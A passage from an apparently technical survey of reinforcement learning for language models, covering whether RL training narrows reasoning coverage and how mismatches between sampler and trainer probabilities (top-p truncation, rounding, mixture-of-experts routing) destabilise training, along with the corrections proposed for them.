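Checking only the final answer can overstate what the base model can do. Wu and colleagues cite work by Wen and others arguing that measures based on many attempts ignore whether the reasoning is correct, and that training looks better when the reasoning is counted. This matters a great deal with thousands of attempts. Answers in the AIME math contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly would almost certainly be right at least once in 8,192 tries. Wu and colleagues found that training makes a model's final answers less varied, which gives it fewer lucky guesses than its base model. However, guessing is a poor explanation for programs that have to pass tests, and on one set of programming problems the earlier ProRL version lost 21 problems and gained 10.

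Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL, argue that reinforcement learning can substantially expand reasoning in areas where the base model was poorly trained. Some of Wu and colleagues' tasks support this. On graphs with 20 vertices, the base model solved almost no problems in its first few attempts but 90 percent within 4,096 attempts, while ProRL solved 88 percent on the first attempt and all of them within eight. Whether this counts as a new ability or easier access to an old one depends on the sampling budget. The comparisons are also between whole training recipes, so they don't show that the KL penalty caused the losses.

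The formula for the optimum suggests that it didn't, at least not directly. With rewards of 0 or 1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least one, so no question should become harder. Wu and colleagues prove this for the ideal case in which each question is optimised separately, whereas a real network shares its parameters across all questions.

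*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) traces the losses to that sharing of parameters and to sampling from the current model. The update for an answer is proportional to its probability, so a zero-probability answer receives none and a rare one receives very little. Common algorithms also score each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of 16 and a success rate of one in 10,000, every answer is wrong in 99.8 percent of groups. Updates for easier problems still change the shared parameters and can make correct answers to the hard ones even rarer.

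Neither clipping nor the KL penalty prevented this in their experiments. The share of ratios outside the clipping range stayed stable on the training batches but grew steadily on other answers. The penalty D(new‖base) also does little to preserve the base model's abilities. If the new model gives probability zero to a correct answer that had a base probability of 0.1 and scales up the rest proportionally, the penalty is only 0.105 nats.

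Nguyen and colleagues reversed the divergence to D(base‖new), which is infinite if the new model drops anything the base can produce. They also trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems:

| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.6% | 66.9% |
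| Standard training | 29.4% | 60.7% |
| Reversed divergence and harder problems | 30.4% | 71.7% |

The method did not always match the base model when given many attempts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 68.8 percent of the Minerva problems within 256 attempts, compared with 70.7 percent for its base. Wu and colleagues found that training on worked solutions instead of the model's own attempts can also widen coverage. With the same starting model and dataset, this maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

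Reversing the divergence preserves old abilities but, like TRPO's limit, it provides little protection against unprecedented outputs.

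## Language-model training when the sampler and the trainer assign different probabilities

The ratios in TRPO and PPO assume that the training program has the probability with which each recorded action was sampled. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program usually writes the answers and another computes the updates. Han and Hu (2026) explain why in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, but a single pass can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished answer. Engineers therefore use an inference engine built for fast writing, such as vLLM (the sampler), and a training engine built for computing gradients, such as FSDP (the trainer).

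Even with the same weights, the sampler and the trainer can give the same token different probabilities. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. The sampler and the trainer add numbers in different orders, and even a single program can change its order when it processes more texts at once. To save time, engineers may also run the sampler at lower precision or on weights that are a few updates old.

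Here P is the trainer's distribution and Q is the sampler's, so the importance weight P/Q corrects the update. Rounding usually preserves absolute continuity, but some common sampling settings do not.

### Top-p and top-k truncation

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p. Both methods delete the other tokens and scale up the rest. Suppose the trainer gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, and the sampler uses top-p with p = 0.95:

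| Token | Trainer, P | Sampler, Q | Weight, P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.375 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | does not exist |

The sampler never produces C, so every weight in the data is 0.96. The mean-weight diagnostic for logged decisions can reveal the missing 0.04 only if the sampler records the probabilities it actually sampled from. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) points out that vLLM by default returns probabilities from before truncation. The recorded probabilities are then 0.60 and 0.36, so every weight is exactly 1 and the diagnostic does not detect the missing 0.04.

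*When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) notes that weighting can't recover the deleted tokens and that the lost probability grows with the length of the answer. If the sampler keeps 99 percent of the trainer's probability at each of 1,000 tokens, all the answers it can write have a combined probability of about 0.00004 under the trainer.

Deleting C also distorts the updates. For each sampled token, a basic update adds the advantage to that token's score, then subtracts the advantage times each token's probability under P from that token's score, with both changes multiplied by a small step size. If every token has an advantage of 1, no token is better than another, so the average change should be zero. With the truncated sampler, the average change is the step size times Q − P, where Q − P is +0.025 for A, +0.015 for B and −0.04 for C. Training therefore makes C rarer even though its advantage is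 the same as the others'. With an advantage of −1, the signs reverse and C becomes more common. Importance weights only multiply these errors by 0.96.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect in a 2-billion-parameter model, using top-k with 20 tokens followed by top-p with p = 0.95. In their training method, the advantages of a group of answers to the same problem add up to zero, but failed answers tend to be longer, so the average over tokens tends to be negative. When answers that reached the length limit counted as failures, the average was negative, and the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability, rose. Leaving those answers out of the update made the average positive, and entropy fell. The difference almost vanished when the sampler didn't truncate, but using exact importance weights removed only 2 percent of it. In longer runs that counted these answers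 as failures, entropy grew out of control and accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8 percent to zero within 50 steps.

### DeepSeek-V3.2's sampling mask

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a fix for this problem called Keep Sampling Mask. The sampler stores the set of tokens it kept at each step, and the trainer calculates its own probabilities over only those tokens. In the example, the trainer then also gets 0.625, 0.375 and 0, so both weights are 1 and a constant advantage no longer changes the scores on average. DeepSeek-AI kept truncation in training because it avoids updates on extremely improbable tokens. The company reports that top-p sampling with the mask also helped the model keep its language consistent.

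Wang and colleagues found that applying the mask in the trainer removed nearly all of the entropy difference. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model for ten steps from a starting accuracy of 78.7 percent. Accuracy fell to 75.3 percent with uncorrected truncation, but rose to 84.2 percent with the mask and to 84.0 percent without truncation. The starting model had already gone through 20 steps of uncorrected training, so part of the gain may be recovery from the damage those steps caused.

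The mask restores absolute continuity by changing P, much as a company can forbid a new policy from taking untried actions. The drawback is also similar, because token C gets no update of its own, even if it begins the only correct solution. If users later run the model without truncation, the model can also sample C again, with a probability that training never directly corrected.

Turning truncation off during training avoids the zeros. *Stale but Stable* (2026) does this and reports that a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats between trainer and sampler remains from other causes. Many developers already use one of these repairs. Wang and colleagues found 55 training setups with published sampler settings, and only seven had an uncorrected mismatch.

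### VeXact and the effect of rounding

Even without truncation, rounding can make the sampler and the trainer assign different probabilities. In May 2026, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduced VeXact, a sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. VeXact uses the same model code and low-level GPU routines as the trainer. These routines always add numbers in the same order, however many texts the GPU processes at once, which slows generation.

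With vLLM as the sampler, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gap in a batch could reach nearly 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one answer from an 8-billion-parameter model, the sampler and the trainer assigned nearly the same probabilities up through the words "The problem states". The next sampled word was "that", while the trainer's most probable continuation was a colon and a line break.

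The researchers ran the same reinforcement learning with each sampler, changing nothing else. The model was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through, and so produce a much larger difference in the output. With vLLM, training reward began to fall after step 280, dropping from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on a separate maths test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the test score reached 0.534. This is strong evidence that small numerical disagreements alone can ruin training.

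KL divergence may not reveal that training is failing. In a separate experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the trainer recalculated the old probability of each sampled token instead of using the one the sampler recorded. Training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, but two aggregate KL estimates stayed almost flat for about 700 steps. Both compared the trainer's new probabilities with its own old ones, so they couldn't measure its disagreement with the sampler.

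When the researchers used the sampler's recorded probabilities instead, the KL estimates rose noticeably, but reward still fell to about 0.4. They suggest that an update can raise a token's probability in the trainer without raising it in the sampler. In a check of the first ten steps of another run, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

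### How small errors build up

Marek and Ryabinin explain the damage with a more general version of the three-token calculation. Whenever Q differs from P, a positive average advantage pulls the trainer towards the sampler and a negative one pushes it away, an effect they call drift. The error can grow because the sampler receives the trainer's new weights after every update and distorts them in the same way again, so the target keeps moving. A pull towards a fixed target would be harmless, because the trainer would eventually match it.

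Their remedy, score centering, calculates the average change that a constant advantage would cause and subtracts it from each update. In the three-token example, it subtracts +0.025, +0.015 and −0.04. Wang and colleagues prove that for truncated sampling this is equivalent to applying the mask. Score centering uses no ratios, so it can't produce huge weights. But it leaves a bias, because it measures the relationship between tokens and rewards at the sampler's frequencies instead of the trainer's.

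Marek and Ryabinin compared score centering with other methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using samplers of decreasing precision. With an 8-bit floating-point sampler, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58 percent accuracy. With the lowest-precision sampler, score centering reached 30 percent, truncated importance weights 12 percent and every other method less than 5 percent. They deliberately made the mismatch severe because they couldn't afford longer runs with milder mismatch.

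### Truncating weights and discarding tokens

Exact importance weights remove drift when Q covers P, but their variance has no upper limit. Weighting whole answers is especially unstable because an answer's weight is the product of its token ratios. If each of 1,000 ratios is 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Most methods therefore weight each token separately. This corrects the probabilities of the next token, but not how often the sampler reaches the preceding text.

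Token weights can also be very large. Truncated importance sampling replaces each weight w with min(w, C), where C is often 2. Masked importance sampling instead gives zero weight to any token whose ratio exceeds C. In both cases no weight exceeds C, so the variance is bounded if the updates themselves are bounded. The price is that part of P's probability no longer counts:

- truncation loses Σ max(P − C·Q, 0);
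- masking loses the sum of P over all tokens with P/Q above C.

If no token's unweighted contribution to the update is larger than b, the bias is at most b times the lost probability. The truncation formula is the formula for δ in the relaxed safety cap, with M = C. The masking formula is essentially the coverage profile. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.01, the sampler gives it 0.001, and C = 2. Truncation counts 0.002 of the trainer's probability and loses 0.008, while masking loses all 0.01.

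Truncation has prevented collapse in some experiments but not in others. In one set of runs in *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), token-level truncation prevented a collapse, while masking only delayed it. When Marek and Ryabinin added random noise to a sampler's weights, training with truncation was stable at the lowest noise level but collapsed after about 180 steps at the middle level and 40 at the highest.

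### Calibrated importance sampling

A fixed cap treats confident and uncertain predictions differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show this by rewriting the weight of a token with trainer probability p as

w = p + (1 − p) · D,

where D is the token's odds under the trainer divided by its odds under the sampler. If D is 5, a token with p = 0.99 has a weight of only 1.04, while one with p = 0.1 has a weight of 4.6. In their measurements, the spread of D hardly depended on p. A fixed cap on w therefore mostly affects uncertain tokens, even when the programs disagree just as much about confident ones.

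Their method, calibrated importance sampling, caps D at 1 + λ instead, which is the same as replacing w with

min(w, 1 + λ(1 − p)).

With the default λ = 2.3, the weights in the example become 1.023 and 3.07. An ordinary cap of 2 would leave the first at 1.04 and cut the second to 2. The method replaces the unbounded variance with a bias equal to the weight it removes, and spreads that bias more evenly between confident and uncertain tokens. It also keeps the cap from getting too close to 1 for nearly certain tokens, where rounding in the stored probabilities would trigger it.

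Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school maths problems and averaged their accuracy on five tests over three runs. IcePop, one of the comparison methods, discards tokens whose ratio of trainer to sampler probability is too high or too low. The FP16 number format rounds more finely than the usual one.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
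| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Weights truncated at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |
| FP16, no reweighting | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |

The calibrated method scored highest for all three models, but it beat IcePop by less than one percentage point each time. The choice of which weights to cap had a much larger effect. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the calibrated method, but accuracy fell to 8.9 percent. Raising unusually small weights as well as capping large ones reduced accuracy to 6.0 percent.

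### Discarding whole answers

Some methods discard an entire answer when the sampler's and trainer's probabilities for it differ too much. Besides using a sampling mask, DeepSeek-V3.2's training drops answers with a negative advantage if the average log ratio of the sampler's probability to the current trainer's exceeds a threshold. DeepSeek-AI reports that this stabilised some training runs.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARM* that an average log ratio can hide large disagreements. If one token's ratio is 10 and the next token's is 0.1, their logarithms average to zero. CARM averages the absolute values instead. In one real answer of 8,619 tokens, the average absolute log ratio was nearly ten times the size of the ordinary average. The researchers also prove a limit on how many tokens in an accepted answer can have extreme ratios. At their threshold of 1.02, at most 8.9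 percent can have a ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.28.

Rejecting answers biases training towards those on which the sampler and the trainer already agree. In a sample batch of 1,024 answers, CARM would have rejected 863, and a similar rule based on the ordinary average would have rejected 669. Despite the lost data, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with CARM averaged 70.4 percent on four maths tests, compared with 67.3 percent for the ordinary average and 64.1 percent without a filter. IcePop scored only 57.9 percent, although it had come close to the best method in Yu and colleagues' experiments. A filter that works well with one model and training setup may therefore not work well with another.

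In the VeXact study, combining truncated token weights with rejection of answers that had a large total mismatch nearly reproduced the reward of the exactly matched run. The researchers could tell which settings worked by comparing them with that run. Without it, they say, the choice of thresholds is largely ad hoc.

### Removing the disagreement at its source

When the sampler and trainer assign exactly the same probabilities, training needs no importance weights. This avoids the variance of the weights without adding bias, but it slows the system and takes more engineering work. Marek and Ryabinin consider complete agreement impractical for large systems because routines with a fixed order of addition use GPUs less efficiently. Many systems also let the sampler keep generating text while the trainer updates the model. Even identical programs then assign different probabilities because they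 run different versions of the model. Exact arithmetic also doesn't restore tokens removed by top-p, so a system that truncates still needs the mask.

Less demanding measures reduce the mismatch without eliminating it. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers record which experts the sampler used for each token and make the trainer use the same ones. They describe this as crucial for stable training of mixture-of-experts models. Switching to FP16 reduces rounding errors, but it barely changed the average score of two of the models in the table.

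### The learning-rate explanation

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the mismatch is partly an optimisation problem. As they trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the mismatch between sampler and trainer grew, then rose sharply at around step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. The gradient had also been growing, which they interpret as increasing noise. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth of its original value suppressed the mismatch. Smaller updates should not have had this effect if rounding alone determined the mismatch. They suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where rounding errors have larger effects.

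Smaller steps can help because, in their calculation, the expected progress from an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate η when η is small, while the penalty for noise is proportional to η². Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the progress to about half but the noise penalty to about a quarter. The direct effect of a consistent bias shrinks only as fast as the progress does, so a lower learning rate doesn't correct an update that points in the wrong direction.

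A low learning rate from the start would waste time, so they use a sudden increase in answer length to decide when to lower it. In their runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. They prove a bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the answer's length. They multiply the step at which answers suddenly lengthen by 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, down to a tenth of its starting value. This schedule stabilised models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It also rescued the run with masked weights and a run in FP16 that had collapsed, and it improved accuracy when added to truncated weights.

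The factor of 1.8 comes from only two models and three candidate schedules for each, so it may not apply elsewhere. The broader claim is compatible with the VeXact result. Replacing the sampler prevented a collapse at the same learning rate, so the numerical disagreement was a cause of that collapse. The learning-rate experiments, which all used mismatched programs, show that update size affects how quickly the disagreement grows. Neither set of experiments shows how much a lower learning rate would help once the two programs agree exactly.
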